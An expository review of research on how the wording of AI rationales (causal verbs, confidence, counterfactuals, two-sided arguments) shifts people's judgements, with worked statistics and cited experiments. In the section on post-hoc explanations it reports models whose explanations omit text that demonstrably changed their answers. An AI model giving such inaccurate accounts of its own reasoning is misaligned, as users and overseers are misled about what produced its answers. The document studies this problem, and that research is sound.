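# How the framing of AI explanations changes people's judgement of them

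## AI rationales and what people judge when they rate them

An AI rationale is any text that an AI system shows as its reasons for an answer. Chatbots that run on large language models routinely produce such text, and users read it to decide whether to believe the answer and what to do about it. The same reasons can be worded in many ways, and *The Psychology of Framing* (Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues, 2024) reviews a large literature in which wording altered how people think, feel and act. Most of that work used messages that people wrote for other people. How far the findings apply to AI rationales depends partly on what people are judging when researchers ask them to rate one.

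### Three kinds of rationale

A reasoning trace is the text that a reasoning model generates before its answer. (Researchers also call it a chain of thought.) Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, describes the process as two steps. Given a question x, the model first generates a trace r, and then generates an answer y from the question and the trace together:

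p(r, y | x) = p(r | x) · p(y | x, r)

Each p is a probability, and the factors follow the order of generation. The trace is already part of the model's input when the answer begins, so its words can affect the answer, but they don't necessarily do so.

A post-hoc explanation comes in the opposite order. The model generates the answer first, and then a text z that justifies it:

p(y, z | x) = p(y | x) · p(z | x, y)

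When someone asks a chatbot why it gave an answer, it produces a post-hoc explanation. This explanation comes too late to have shaped the answer, so at best it describes what did, and it can fail badly at that. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers inserted their own text into models' reasoning traces, which changed the answers, and then asked the models to explain the change. In more than 90 per cent of the cases with the most extreme hints, the explanation left out the inserted text.

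A reasoning summary is a shortened rewrite of a trace, which users see instead of the trace itself. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, the developer guide for its Claude models, a second model writes the summary, the model that does the reasoning never receives it, and no setting returns the raw trace. Newer Claude models hide even the summary unless a developer asks for it. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* describes a similar arrangement, with hidden raw reasoning and an optional summary. In that guide's sample, which asks for the capital of France, the summary mentions adding a hint of the charm of Paris, but the answer is a single plain sentence that doesn't include any. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) lists DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral as showing raw traces to ordinary users in March 2026. OpenAI's downloadable gpt-oss models also output raw traces, as OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain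 of thought in gpt-oss* explains.

A summary that is never fed back to the reasoning model cannot have influenced its answer. It accurately describes how the model reached that answer only if the trace did and the rewriting kept the important parts.

### One answer in several framings

Framing is the wording, structure or presentation that a writer can vary while keeping the claims and evidence the same, or nearly so. The small differences that remain matter, as an invented example shows. Suppose a user writes to a chatbot: "I always sleep better after an evening walk. Does walking after dinner help people fall asleep?" The user also pastes in results from a survey of 2,000 adults, in which people who walked after dinner fell asleep 12 minutes sooner, on average, than people who did not. The chatbot answers yes. Its rationale could take any of these forms.

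| Version | Rationale | Content compared with the associative version |
|---|---|---|
| Associative | "In a survey of 2,000 adults, walking after dinner was associated with falling asleep 12 minutes sooner." | Starting point |
| Causal | "In a survey of 2,000 adults, walking after dinner led people to fall asleep 12 minutes sooner." | Same evidence, stronger claim |
| Confident | "There is no doubt about this. In a survey of 2,000 adults, walking after dinner was associated with falling asleep 12 minutes sooner." | Same evidence and same finding, plus a claim about certainty |
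| Two-sided | The associative sentence, then: "Against this, good sleepers may simply have more energy for walks, and a survey cannot rule that out." | Same evidence, plus a new argument |

Each of the three changes alters the content at least slightly. *Equivalence and emphasis frames* separates frames that present logically equivalent information from frames that stress different aspects of a subject. An equivalent reframing of the walking result would be that people who skipped the walk took 12 minutes longer to fall asleep. Replacing "was associated with" with "led people to" is a bigger change because it introduces causal wording, which presents one thing as producing another (as in "causes", "leads to" or "because") and so claims more than a correlation. The coders in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* graded such statements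 on a seven-point scale and placed "drinking wine is associated with increased cancer rates" well below "drinking wine increases cancer risk".

Readers may see less difference between associative and causal wording than there is. Gershman and Ullman (2023), in *Causal implicatures from correlational statements*, showed American volunteers sentences saying that one made-up substance "is associated with an increased risk of" another, and asked which causal claim was more likely. With a choice of two directions, 87 per cent picked the first substance as the cause. Most still chose the causal reading in a follow-up study that let them answer that a third factor lay behind both. Even with the bare phrase "is associated with", 47 per cent favoured one causal reading or the other. These were short human-written sentences with nonsense names, so the figures do not transfer directly to AI rationales.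 They do mean that the associative version in the table is not a neutral baseline, and that if a study finds little difference between associative and causal wording, it may be because readers inferred a cause from the associative wording too.

In decision research, a framing effect usually means that equivalent descriptions lead to different choices, which seems irrational. Flusberg and colleagues argue instead that people respond sensibly to messages that communicate different information. A reader who rates the causal version higher may have been swayed by the causal verb, or may have assumed that the writer had grounds for choosing it. Similarly, if a system's stated confidence tracked its accuracy, people would be wrong to ignore it. A two-sided explanation, which argues both for and against the AI's answer, is longer than a one-sided explanation and contains an extra argument, so a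 comparison of the two has to separate the effects of those differences from the effect of the format.

### Five different judgements

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018), a survey of how people explain things to one another, treats an explanation as an answer to a why-question. When an AI system answers yes to whether walkers fall asleep sooner, its rationale could answer either of two such questions: why walkers fall asleep sooner, which is about people and sleep, or why the system answered yes, which is about a computer program. A good answer to the first can be a false answer to the second, and the wording of a rationale rarely shows which question it is meant to answer.

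Readers may be asked whether the claim is true, in this case whether evening walks help people fall asleep. Their answers will draw on prior belief, which is what they thought of the claim before they saw the rationale. Explanatory quality, which is separate from truth, is how good a reader judges an explanation to be. Researchers usually collect these judgements on a rating scale. Miller reports that people find statistical generalisations unsatisfying as explanations unless they come with an underlying cause, so a reader could fully believe the associative version and still rate it low.

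Rating scales often blend these judgements. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes the goodness of an explanation, which independent researchers can check against a list, from satisfaction, the degree to which users feel they understand the system. Its satisfaction scale has one item on whether the explanation is detailed enough and another on whether it helps the user judge when to trust the software. A user could agree strongly with the first and not at all with the second, and a total score would not show the difference.

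People also judge the machine. Faithfulness is how accurately a rationale reflects what produced the model's answer. Readers can rate only perceived faithfulness, which is how faithful they believe the rationale to be. Trust in the system is broader, since it also covers answers the reader has not seen yet. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) describes trust as an attitude and reliance as observable behaviour, namely acting on or accepting an AI answer, whatever the user says about trusting it. Over-reliance is accepting wrong advice, under-reliance is rejecting right advice, and appropriate reliance requires telling right advice from wrong. One measure of failure is the false acceptance rate, the share of wrong AI answers that users judge correct. If a study shows people 20 wrong answers and they judge 7 of them correct, the rate is 35 per cent.

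People's attitudes to AI don't always match their behaviour. In the interviews behind *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students described AI as poor at mathematics but kept relying on it because nothing else was available at two in the morning. Chat logs are not enough to show whether attitude and behaviour match, because, as *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out, they record what users type next but miss most private beliefs and later decisions.

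In the walking example, the scores can diverge widely. A reader might give the causal version 6 out of 7 as an explanation because it supplies a cause, although the survey supports only the weaker associative claim. If the system would have answered yes without any survey, because the user's opening remark favoured walking, then the rationale misdescribes the origin of the answer, however well it reads. The claim about walking may still be true. The rationale "I answered yes because you told me that walks help you" would be faithful but would persuade almost nobody. Reliance can also differ from trust, since a person with a low opinion of chatbots may take the walk anyway because there is little to lose, and a person who trusts the system may stay in because it is raining.

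With real AI output, too, people don't necessarily prefer the format that best helps them find mistakes. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, gave 50 participants reasoning from OpenAI's GPT-5 in six formats. They used only problems on which all six formats had reached the correct answer, then planted a single known error in each of 42 traces. Participants preferred formats that set out a plan or split the problem into parts, but they located errors better in plain step-by-step text. With the formats they preferred, they also flagged sound reasoning as wrong more often, and they showed high trust and little willingness to check.

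### Plausibility and faithfulness

Plausibility is how convincing a rationale or claim seems to a reader. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish it from faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects a system's actual reasoning, and criticize researchers for conflating the two. They imagine a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the program's actual reasoning. If the explanation is convincing but unfaithful, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

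From this they conclude that human ratings have no place in an evaluation of faithfulness. People who already understood the model well enough to check an explanation would not need one, so their ratings measure plausibility. This rule is slightly too strong. A user who pasted in the survey only after the system had answered could rule it out as a cause of the answer. But the user could not learn this from the rationale alone.

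An explanation that helps users make better decisions is not necessarily faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to accept the answers with highlighted words, and their accuracy would rise, although the highlights had nothing to do with how the system worked. They also doubt that any explanation is perfectly faithful, since every explanation simplifies, and they call for judging faithfulness by degree rather than as a yes or no.

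Later work has kept the distinction and added to it. Sun treats utility, whether an explanation helps people reach a goal, as a third dimension. In the position paper *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) judge language models' explanations of their own answers to be highly plausible and questionably faithful. They propose that researchers also evaluate actionability, which is whether an explanation helps people make informed decisions and take suitable action. They hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, yet they also recommend treating these texts as arguments for people to weigh, not as records of how the model reached its answer. The second position seems sounder for claims that a reader can check. The objection about good sleepers, for example, is worth having whether or not it played any part in the model's answer. The first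 position holds for the judge with the reoffending score, who needs to know what the program used.

The basic test of faithfulness is to change or remove something and see whether the output changes. If the rationale gives the survey as a reason for the answer, a researcher deletes the survey from the user's message and asks again. A switch from "yes" to "unclear" supports the rationale, and an unchanged "yes" counts against it. Jacovi and Goldberg describe this as erasure, along with the reverse test, in which the researcher deletes what the explanation presents as unimportant and expects the answer to stay the same. With a reasoning trace, the researcher can edit the trace itself. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that a language model can answer the same input differently on different occasions, and that a missing comma can be enough to change its output. A single run therefore proves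 little, and researchers need to repeat the test and compare the results with those from edits that should not matter.

### Main effects, interactions and effect sizes

Experiments on framing report results in a few standard terms. Suppose a researcher shows one group of readers the associative version and another the causal version, and asks both to rate explanatory quality from 1 to 7. Half of each group already believes that evening walks help with sleep, and half doubts it. The averages, again invented, are as follows.

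| Prior belief | Associative wording | Causal wording | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believers | 4.6 | 5.4 | 0.8 |
| Doubters | 3.8 | 4.0 | 0.2 |

Causal wording raises ratings by 0.8 points among believers and 0.2 among doubters. The main effect of wording is the average of these gains, 0.5 points. An interaction means that the size or direction of an effect depends on another factor, here the kind of reader. The interaction is the difference between the two gains, 0.6 points. The main effect can mislead on its own. If causal wording raised believers' ratings by half a point and lowered doubters' by the same amount, the main effect would be zero even though both groups' ratings had changed.

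Half a point is a bigger difference on a 7-point scale than on a 100-point scale. A standardised effect size removes the units. The most common one, Cohen's d, divides the difference between two averages by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual ratings vary around their average. If the standard deviation is 1.25 points, the main effect above has d = 0.5 / 1.25 = 0.4. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. At d = 0.4, the two groups' ratings overlap a great deal. If one reader is picked at random from each group, the reader of the causal version will give the higher rating about 61 times in 100.

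Hoffman and colleagues tested their satisfaction scale on deliberately good and bad human-written explanations of things such as cruise control. The good ones averaged 42.75 and the bad ones 30.00, a very large difference (d = 1.5). But there were only eight raters, and they call the result marginally significant, with a reported p-value just under 0.08. Even that p-value is doubtful, because the test statistic printed beside it would imply a p-value above 0.5.

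## Causal wording and ratings of explanatory quality

Psychologists have tested causal wording most directly on short, human-written reports of scientific studies. In *Determinants of Judgments of Explanatory Power*, Colombo, Bucher and Sprenger (2017) describe two experiments that varied one phrase while keeping the evidence the same, much as in the associative and causal versions of the walking rationale. They wanted to know whether causal wording changes how good an explanation seems, because newspapers and magazines often describe findings in causal terms that the research does not support.

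### One phrase changed in four short reports

The researchers used pre-tests to choose their wording and topics. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, 44 people read eight statements such as "X co-occurs with Y" and rated on a seven-point scale how strongly they agreed that each expressed a causal relation. Based on these ratings, the researchers classed "leads to" and "causes" as strong causal framing, "is associated with" as weak and "co-occurs with" as neutral. Another 42 people rated the credibility of 24 hypotheses, all phrased with "co-occurs with" so that no causal verb could influence the answers. The researchers kept two hypotheses from each end of the ratings. The high-credibility hypotheses linked anabolic steroids with physical strength, and well-being with frequent smiling. The low-credibility hypotheses linked eating pizza with immunity to flu,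 and drinking apple juice with anorexia.

For each hypothesis, they wrote a report of a made-up study, with a headline and five sentences. One headline reads "Consuming anabolic steroids leads to physical strength". In the text below, university researchers study 240 people, find that regular steroid users are stronger than the rest, rule out family health history, age and sex as explanations, and conclude that the study supports the hypothesis. The associative version replaces "leads to" with "is associated with" but gives the same account of the study and its results.

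The study used a 2 × 2 within-subject design that crossed two levels of credibility with two wordings. Every participant read one report of each of the four kinds, in random order. Two versions of the materials swapped the wordings between hypotheses, so that a difference between topics such as pizza and apple juice would not be mistaken for a difference between verbs. After each report, participants rated its hypothesis for explanatory quality, not truth, by indicating their agreement with the statement "The researchers' hypothesis explains the results of the study" from −3 (strongly disagree) to +3 (strongly agree).

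The first experiment compared "leads to" with "is associated with". The second, with new participants, compared "causes" with "is associated with".

| | Experiment 1: "leads to" | Experiment 2: "causes" |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 203 | 208 |
| Main effect of credibility | 0.30 | 0.58 |
| Main effect of wording | None detected (p = 0.37) | 0.13 |
| Interaction of wording and credibility | None detected (p = 0.08) | 0.15 |

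The effect sizes in the table are partial eta squared, the share of the variation in ratings that a factor accounts for, excluding variation due to other factors. In this design it equals F / (F + n − 1), where F is the test statistic and n is the number of participants. For wording in the second experiment, that gives 31.0 / (31.0 + 207) = 0.13.

The word "causes" raised ratings of the incredible hypotheses (d = 0.545) but made no detectable difference to ratings of the credible ones. The interaction therefore matters more than the main effect, which averages across the two kinds of hypothesis.

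### How small is the effect?

Colombo and colleagues conclude from both experiments that causal framing plays a "small to negligible" role. That is a fair summary of the results for "leads to". Every participant rated both wordings, so an experiment with 203 people had roughly an 80 per cent chance of detecting an average change of a fifth of a standard deviation, and no such change appeared.

The summary does not fit the numbers for "causes". The main effect is just below the usual benchmark for a large partial eta squared, and the interaction is just above it (0.01 is small, 0.06 medium and 0.14 large). These benchmarks make effects in within-subject experiments look larger, because the calculation leaves out the stable differences between generous and harsh raters. But a d of 0.545 is also a medium effect. If ratings were about as spread out as in the first experiment, it amounts to at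 least three-quarters of a point on the seven-point scale.

A third experiment in the same paper provides a better benchmark for the effect of causal wording. In it, 207 people read reports in which the made-up study had either about 5 participants or about 10,000. The larger sample raised ratings, with a partial eta squared of 0.126. Colombo and colleagues treat this as a real and proper influence on judgement, since a larger sample is better evidence. Replacing "is associated with" with "causes" had an average effect of the same size, even though it added no evidence.

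In their defence, credibility had a far bigger effect than wording, and they argue that in practice people mostly care about explanations they find at least somewhat credible, where wording made no difference. But later in the paper they describe most explanations in newspapers and magazines as surprising or otherwise incredible, and warn that causal framing may give readers of such explanations "a deceptive sense of understanding". If that is right, wording matters in a common case. It would be fairer to say that "causes" had no detectable effect on hypotheses people already found believable and a medium effect on hypotheses they found absurd. Neither experiment tested the many claims in between, on which a reader has no firm view, and these include much of what people ask chatbots about.

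Readers who gave "causes" a higher rating may also not have been making a mistake. "Drinking apple juice causes anorexia" would, if true, explain why the juice drinkers in the report had more anorexia, whereas "is associated with" only restates the result. A careful reader could therefore agree more strongly that the causal hypothesis explains the findings without thinking it more likely to be true. It would be a mistake to conclude that the hypothesis does explain the findings just because it would if true, but a single rating can't show whether a reader did this.

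This reading leaves open why "causes" did not raise ratings of the credible hypotheses. Their ratings had room to rise, at least in the first experiment, where they averaged 1.14 on a scale that goes up to 3. Readers who already think that steroids build muscle probably assume causation whichever verb they see. That would fit Gershman and Ullman's finding that many people infer causation from associative sentences, even ones about nonsense substances.

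### Why "causes" and not "leads to"?

Colombo and colleagues describe "leads to" as implicit causal language and "causes" as explicit. "Leads to" can also describe a mere sequence, as when one meeting leads to another, so readers may have taken it as a weaker causal claim. The 44 people in the pre-test did put both phrases in the strong category, but they were asked about causation and saw only bare sentences about X and Y. In the main experiments, people read a whole report about steroids or pizza, and nobody drew their attention to the verb.

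Readers also seem to sort causal phrases into fewer categories than writers do. According to a British Psychological Society summary, Adams and colleagues concluded from a study of news headlines that readers have three broad categories: direct cause, can cause, and a large group of moderate statements. Participants treated "may", "might" and "could" as interchangeable, and rated them no higher than a purely correlational statement. *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases* mentions a German research team that dropped the distinction between associative and ambiguous wording after a pilot test. If some readers put "leads to" in the same moderate group as "is associated with", the first experiment compared two phrases that meant nearly the same to them.

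Both experiments used the same associative baseline, so a weak contrast with it cannot be the whole explanation. People's interpretation of that baseline also varies between studies. In Gershman and Ullman's first study, people who had to choose a causal direction for the bare sentence "X is associated with Y" picked Y as the cause 77 per cent of the time when X and Y were made-up names. That preference disappeared in their second study.

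Another possibility, based on the published figures, is that the participants differed as well as the verbs. The incredible hypotheses averaged +0.26 in the first experiment, but Colombo and colleagues report in a shorter conference version of the paper that they received negative ratings in the second. Half of the reports in the second experiment contained "causes", which raised ratings, so the associative half must have scored even lower. These associative reports were identical in the two experiments, so participants in the second apparently rated the same text more harshly. The gap between credible and incredible hypotheses was also twice as large in the second experiment (d = 1.35, against 0.67 in the first).

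This could have happened in at least two ways. The two groups may have differed, since about a third of the participants in the first experiment came from India, compared with about a fifth in the second, and nobody assigned people to the two experiments at random. Alternatively, people who had just read a report with "causes" may have marked down the next one for offering only an association. That effect would come from the within-subject design and would not carry over to a chatbot user, who normally sees one wording.

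The standardised main effects of wording in the two experiments differ by at least three standard errors, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. But the verb is only one possible cause. Both experiments also used the same two incredible hypotheses, so while the statistics support generalising to other people, they provide little evidence about other incredible hypotheses.

### An added reason: smoking and lung cancer

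Writers who use causal wording usually also give a reason. *Explanation of observational data engenders a causal belief about smoking and cancer* (Myint, Leek and Jager, 2018) tested the effect of adding a reason, using a quiz in a large online course on data analysis.

The students had just learned to classify analyses by their goals. An inferential analysis aims to describe an association in a larger population, and a causal one aims to learn how changing one thing affects another on average. The quiz question described researchers who found a strong relationship between smoking and lung cancer in a random sample of people and claimed that the two were related in the population. The correct label was "inferential". About half of the students, chosen at random, also read that the researchers thought the relationship existed because cigarette smoke contains carcinogens, such as arsenic and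 benzene, which make lung cells cancerous.

In January 2013, 20,257 students answered. The course software could show only four answers at a time, so the researchers analysed each set of options separately. Among the 5,088 students who chose between inferential, causal, predictive and mechanistic, 31.8 per cent of those who saw the extra sentence picked "causal", against 16.6 per cent of those who did not, a difference of 15.2 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 12.8 to 17.5). With the extra sentence, the share of correct answers fell from 76.9 to 59.9 per cent. In the two other sets that included "causal", the differences in how many students picked it were 14.5 and 15.8 points. When the course ran again in October 2013, these differences were between 14.3 and 19.9 points among a much smaller group of students.

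Students who did not have "causal" as an option still made more mistakes after reading the reason. Their correct answers fell from 88.2 to 80.9 per cent, and the share who chose "mechanistic", the remaining option closest to "causal", rose from 1.4 to 5.6 per cent.

This is strong evidence that the added sentence changed how students classified the study, but weaker evidence that its causal wording did. The sentence has causal phrases in it ("the reason for", "because", "make"), but it also supplies a mechanism that the other group never saw. No one rated how good the explanation was. Myint and colleagues point out that the sentence was forceful and that students may have relied on already knowing that smoking causes lung cancer. They expect a smaller effect with a less familiar example.

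The answer options may also account for some of the 15 points, because the course defined each type of analysis by its goal. The extra sentence shows that the researchers had a cause in mind, so a student could reasonably infer that their goal was causal without overestimating what the data could support.

The result seems to conflict with the experiments on steroids and pizza, since the link between smoking and cancer is highly credible, but the two studies measured different things. Readers who already accept a cause may not rate an explanation higher for using a stronger verb, yet may still mistake the kind of study behind it when someone adds a mechanism. With the walking rationale, they would make this mistake if they took the survey for an experiment because the chatbot added that gentle exercise relaxes the body. Nobody has tested this with AI text. Myint and colleagues suggest following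 an explanation with a warning against reading it causally, but they did not test such a warning.

### Explanations of an AI's predictions

Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, tried a warning with explanations attributed to an AI system. The explanations were counterfactual, which means they describe how the output would have differed if some input had been different. An example is that a bank's system would have approved a loan if the applicant had earned more.

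In the first experiment, 93 people from Britain and Ireland imagined advising a friend, Tom, who wanted a higher salary. They considered nine factors. Some, such as education, plausibly raise a salary. Others, such as owning an office plant, are unrelated to it, and a few, such as renting a penthouse, are more likely to result from a high salary. A control group heard nothing about AI. A second group learned that an AI system had used these factors to predict that Tom earned less than £30,000. A third group also read a counterfactual for each factor, such as that the system would have predicted at least £30,000 if Tom had owned an office plant.

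Everyone then rated, from 0 to 100, how strongly they expected people with each factor to earn more, and whether they would recommend that Tom adopt it to try to raise his salary. The recommendation measured causal belief, because people could see renting a penthouse as a good sign of high pay but would recommend it to Tom for this purpose only if they thought it could raise his salary.

People who read the counterfactuals gave higher recommendation ratings than the other two groups (p < 0.001 for both comparisons). The prediction alone made no detectable difference (p = 0.74). Compared with the prediction alone, the counterfactuals also didn't change how well people thought the factors predicted salary (p = 0.36), so the higher recommendations did not come from people thinking the factors predicted salary better. The groups did not differ significantly for education and employment sector,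 where recommendations were already high.

Participants treated the counterfactuals in the experiment as partly about salaries, although every one was a statement about a computer program. They confused the two why-questions from the previous section by wrongly applying what they learned about the system to the world. The usual worry about rationales is that people make this mistake in the opposite direction.

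The effect was small (eta squared of 0.03), and Tešić and Hahn considered the experiment underpowered, so they repeated it with 271 people. Half of the groups also saw a note. The version for people who read counterfactuals explained that AI systems learn correlations, that the explanations described those correlations, and that a factor can be correlated with a higher salary without causing it. The note lowered recommendations in the counterfactual group (p = 0.01) to a level the researchers could not distinguish from that of people who saw only the prediction. It had no detectable effect in the other groups.

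Without the note, counterfactuals again produced higher recommendations than the prediction alone, though the evidence for the difference was weaker (p = 0.02). This time the prediction alone also raised recommendations above the control group's, so some people may read a cause into an AI's output even without an explanation.

The note is promising, but the experiment tested it under favorable conditions. Participants saw it on its own page and again before they answered, so it was far more prominent than the small print under a chatbot's reply. They may also have taken it as a hint about the answers the researchers wanted. People may have been misled by the counterfactual wording "if ... would have", or simply by learning that the program's prediction depended on the plant. The experiment can't separate these explanations because no group read the same information in plainly associative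 form, such as "the system tends to predict higher salaries for people with office plants".

Two other studies compared ways of wording explanations for an AI's decisions, and neither found an advantage for "because". In *Features of Explainability*, Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022) had 127 people learn the decisions of a simulated app that judged whether drivers were over the alcohol limit. Some participants read that John was over the limit because he drank five units, some read the counterfactual that he would have been under it if he had drunk three, and some read only the decision. Participants who read counterfactuals gave higher ratings for satisfaction and trust than those who read "because" sentences, but the two groups were equally good at predicting the app's next decisions.

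Celar and Byrne (2023), in *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions*, matched the content more closely and had people rate the helpfulness of each explanation as they read it. A group of 177 people rated "because" sentences lower than counterfactuals (partial eta squared of 0.11). A second group of 173 also rated them lower, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.068). The difference was also not significant in two further experiments in which all the app's decisions were wrong. The preference was about as strong for an unfamiliar app that judged the safety of chemicals as for the alcohol app. The content still differed slightly, since a "because" sentence might refer to drinking "few units" and the counterfactual to "more units".

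These are the closest existing experiments to a test of causal phrasing in AI rationales. They show that ratings of an AI's explanation can change when the content barely does. But they compare two kinds of causal wording, since "because he drank five units" and "if he had drunk three" both present drinking as what made the difference. It remains unknown how much either wording raises ratings compared with a sentence that only states an association.

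### Causal phrasing in reasoning traces

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have changed only the causal phrasing of an AI reasoning trace and had readers rate both versions. Evidence for the effect of the word "causes" comes from human-written reports of studies by university researchers, a source readers may trust more or less than they trust a chatbot. The experiments on AI used one-sentence explanations.

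A trace also uses causal words in more than one way. In the walking example, a model could write "people fall asleep sooner because walking relaxes them", which is a claim about people. It could also write "the survey found a 12-minute difference, so the answer is yes", where "so" marks an inference, not a cause, or "I answered yes because of the survey", which is a claim about the model. The findings on steroids and pizza apply to claims like the first. For those, the best guess is that changing "is associated with" to "causes" would have little effect on ratings when the reader already believes the claim, but might raise them when the reader finds it far-fetched. None of the experiments covers the "so" of an inference. Tešić and Hahn's results are relevant to claims about the model, but the study measured what people came to believe about salaries, not how good they thought the explanations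 were.

Cedro and Martens (2026) already recommend more causal wording in AI explanations. In *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations*, they draw on linguistics and social science to argue that an explanation should read as a connected story with causes and effects. They contrast two explanations of why a loan applicant was judged a good credit risk. One lists five factors and the numerical contribution of each. In the other, the size of the loan "pushes" the decision toward bad credit risk, the applicant's age "pulls" it back, and "as a result" the favourable factors outweigh the unfavourable ones.

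Cedro and Martens propose seven automatic measures of such storytelling. One is how much harder a text becomes for a language model to predict when its sentences are shuffled. These measures describe only the text, so a high score is not evidence that people will rate the explanation higher. Asking readers to compare the two loan explanations would not isolate the effect of causal wording, because the story version also leaves out the numerical contributions.

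Readers' preference for causal phrasing might be justified if correct answers used it more often. *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right* (2026) gives some evidence that they do, from rationales that language models wrote while classifying classroom talk. Rationales for correct classifications had 0.18 causal markers, such as "because" and "therefore", per 100 words, compared with 0.12 for wrong ones (p = 0.015). The difference is far too small to help anyone judge a single answer. At those rates, a 200-word rationale would contain 0.36 markers on average if the answer was right and 0.24 if it was wrong, so most rationales of that length would contain none in either case.

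## How readers' prior beliefs change the effect

In the experiments on steroids and pizza, the word "causes" raised ratings only for hypotheses that readers found hard to believe. Prior belief may change how much the wording matters. People may also rate explanations of believable claims higher whatever the wording. Either effect can occur without the other, as these invented ratings of the walking rationale show (on a scale from 1 to 7).

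| Pattern | Readers | Associative wording | Causal wording | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief only raises ratings | Believers | 5.0 | 5.4 | 0.4 |
| | Doubters | 3.5 | 3.9 | 0.4 |
| Belief changes the effect of wording | Believers | 5.0 | 5.1 | 0.1 |
| | Doubters | 3.5 | 4.2 | 0.7 |

Believers give higher ratings than doubters in both patterns, but only the second is an interaction.

There is good evidence that people judge arguments more kindly when the conclusion is believable. *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* describes a classic experiment with syllogisms, short arguments in which two statements are supposed to guarantee a third. Participants judged whether each argument was logically valid, and they accepted about 90 per cent of the invalid arguments that had believable conclusions.

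Showing that belief changes the size of an effect is harder, because the answer can depend on the scale used to measure it. Trippas, Kellen and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*, discuss an earlier analysis which suggested that a well-known interaction between belief and validity might be an artefact of standard statistical methods. Suppose a change to an argument makes it one standard deviation more convincing to everyone. If 50 per cent of doubters accepted it before, 84 per cent will accept it now, a gain of 34 percentage points. If 84 per cent of believers accepted it before, 98 per cent will accept it now, a gain of 14 points. The gain is smaller among believers only because more of them already accepted the argument.

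### Arguments for and against commonsense answers

*Arguments that Alter Minds* (Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of prior plausibility and AI rationales. It appeared at the ACL computational linguistics conference in July 2026. The researchers took 100 multiple-choice questions about everyday life, half from Social IQa, a benchmark about social situations, and half from CommonsenseQA, which tests general knowledge of the world. They kept each question's correct answer and one randomly chosen wrong answer. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote one rationale for and one against each of the 200 answers. For example, one question asks where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private. The rationale for "bedroom" is that bedrooms are private and quiet, and the rationale against it is that many people share theirs.

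Participants rated the plausibility of an answer from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely), with 3 labelled "plausible" and 4 "likely". Five people rated each answer with the supporting rationale, five with the opposing one and five with both, giving 3,000 ratings. Seventeen language models gave another 13,600, rating every answer under the same three conditions and with no rationale. The researchers took the 1,000 human ratings without a rationale from *Plausibly Problematic Questions in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for Commonsense Reasoning* (Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2024). The average human ratings were as follows.

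| Answers | No rationale | Supporting | Opposing | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social IQa, correct | 4.11 | 3.84 | 2.72 | 3.36 |
| Social IQa, wrong | 2.34 | 2.81 | 1.85 | 2.39 |
| CommonsenseQA, correct | 4.35 | 3.91 | 3.28 | 3.70 |
| CommonsenseQA, wrong | 2.41 | 2.86 | 1.96 | 2.24 |

Supporting rationales raised people's ratings of wrong answers by almost half a point but lowered their ratings of correct answers, by 0.26 points on Social IQa and 0.44 on CommonsenseQA. These changes nearly cancelled out, so the average rating across all answers rose by 0.1 points on Social IQa and stayed the same on CommonsenseQA. In contrast, supporting rationales raised the language models' ratings of correct answers too, by 0.25 to 0.42 points.

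Palta and colleagues use Paul Grice's theory of conversation to suggest why an argument for an answer can make it seem less likely. In Grice's theory, listeners expect speakers to say as much as they need to and no more. If someone argues that an obvious answer is plausible, a listener may therefore infer that it is at most plausible. The rating scale may also have contributed, because its midpoint was labelled "plausible". A rater who read the rationale as an argument for that rating would raise a 2 to a 3 and lower a 5 to a 3. Researchers could test this by relabelling the midpoint.

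### Anchoring, ceilings and regression to the mean

Palta and colleagues also fitted a regression to the changes in ratings, separately for correct and wrong answers. Its form is:

change = b × (initial rating − 3) + c

The initial rating is the average without a rationale, and c depends on the type of rationale. For correct answers on Social IQa, b is −0.46, and c is 0.24 for supporting rationales and −0.88 for opposing ones. An average correct answer started at 4.11, so the predicted change with a supporting rationale is −0.46 × 1.11 + 0.24 = −0.27, close to the observed drop. With supporting rationales, the equation predicts that ratings of these answers rise if they started below about 3.5 and fall if they started above it. Across both benchmarks and both kinds of answer, b for human raters is between −0.46 and −0.55.

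A negative b means that the change becomes more negative as the initial rating rises. With a supporting rationale, a correct answer that started at 3.5 is predicted to hardly move, while one that started at 4.5 is predicted to fall by 0.45. With an opposing rationale, the predicted falls are 1.11 and 1.57. Palta and colleagues misread the equation as showing a strong anchoring effect, in which a higher initial rating leads to a smaller change. Participants also had no first judgement of their own to hold on to, because other people had given the initial ratings in the earlier study.

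A ceiling effect, where ratings have little room to rise, could explain why supporting rationales did not raise ratings that already averaged more than 4, but not why those ratings fell.

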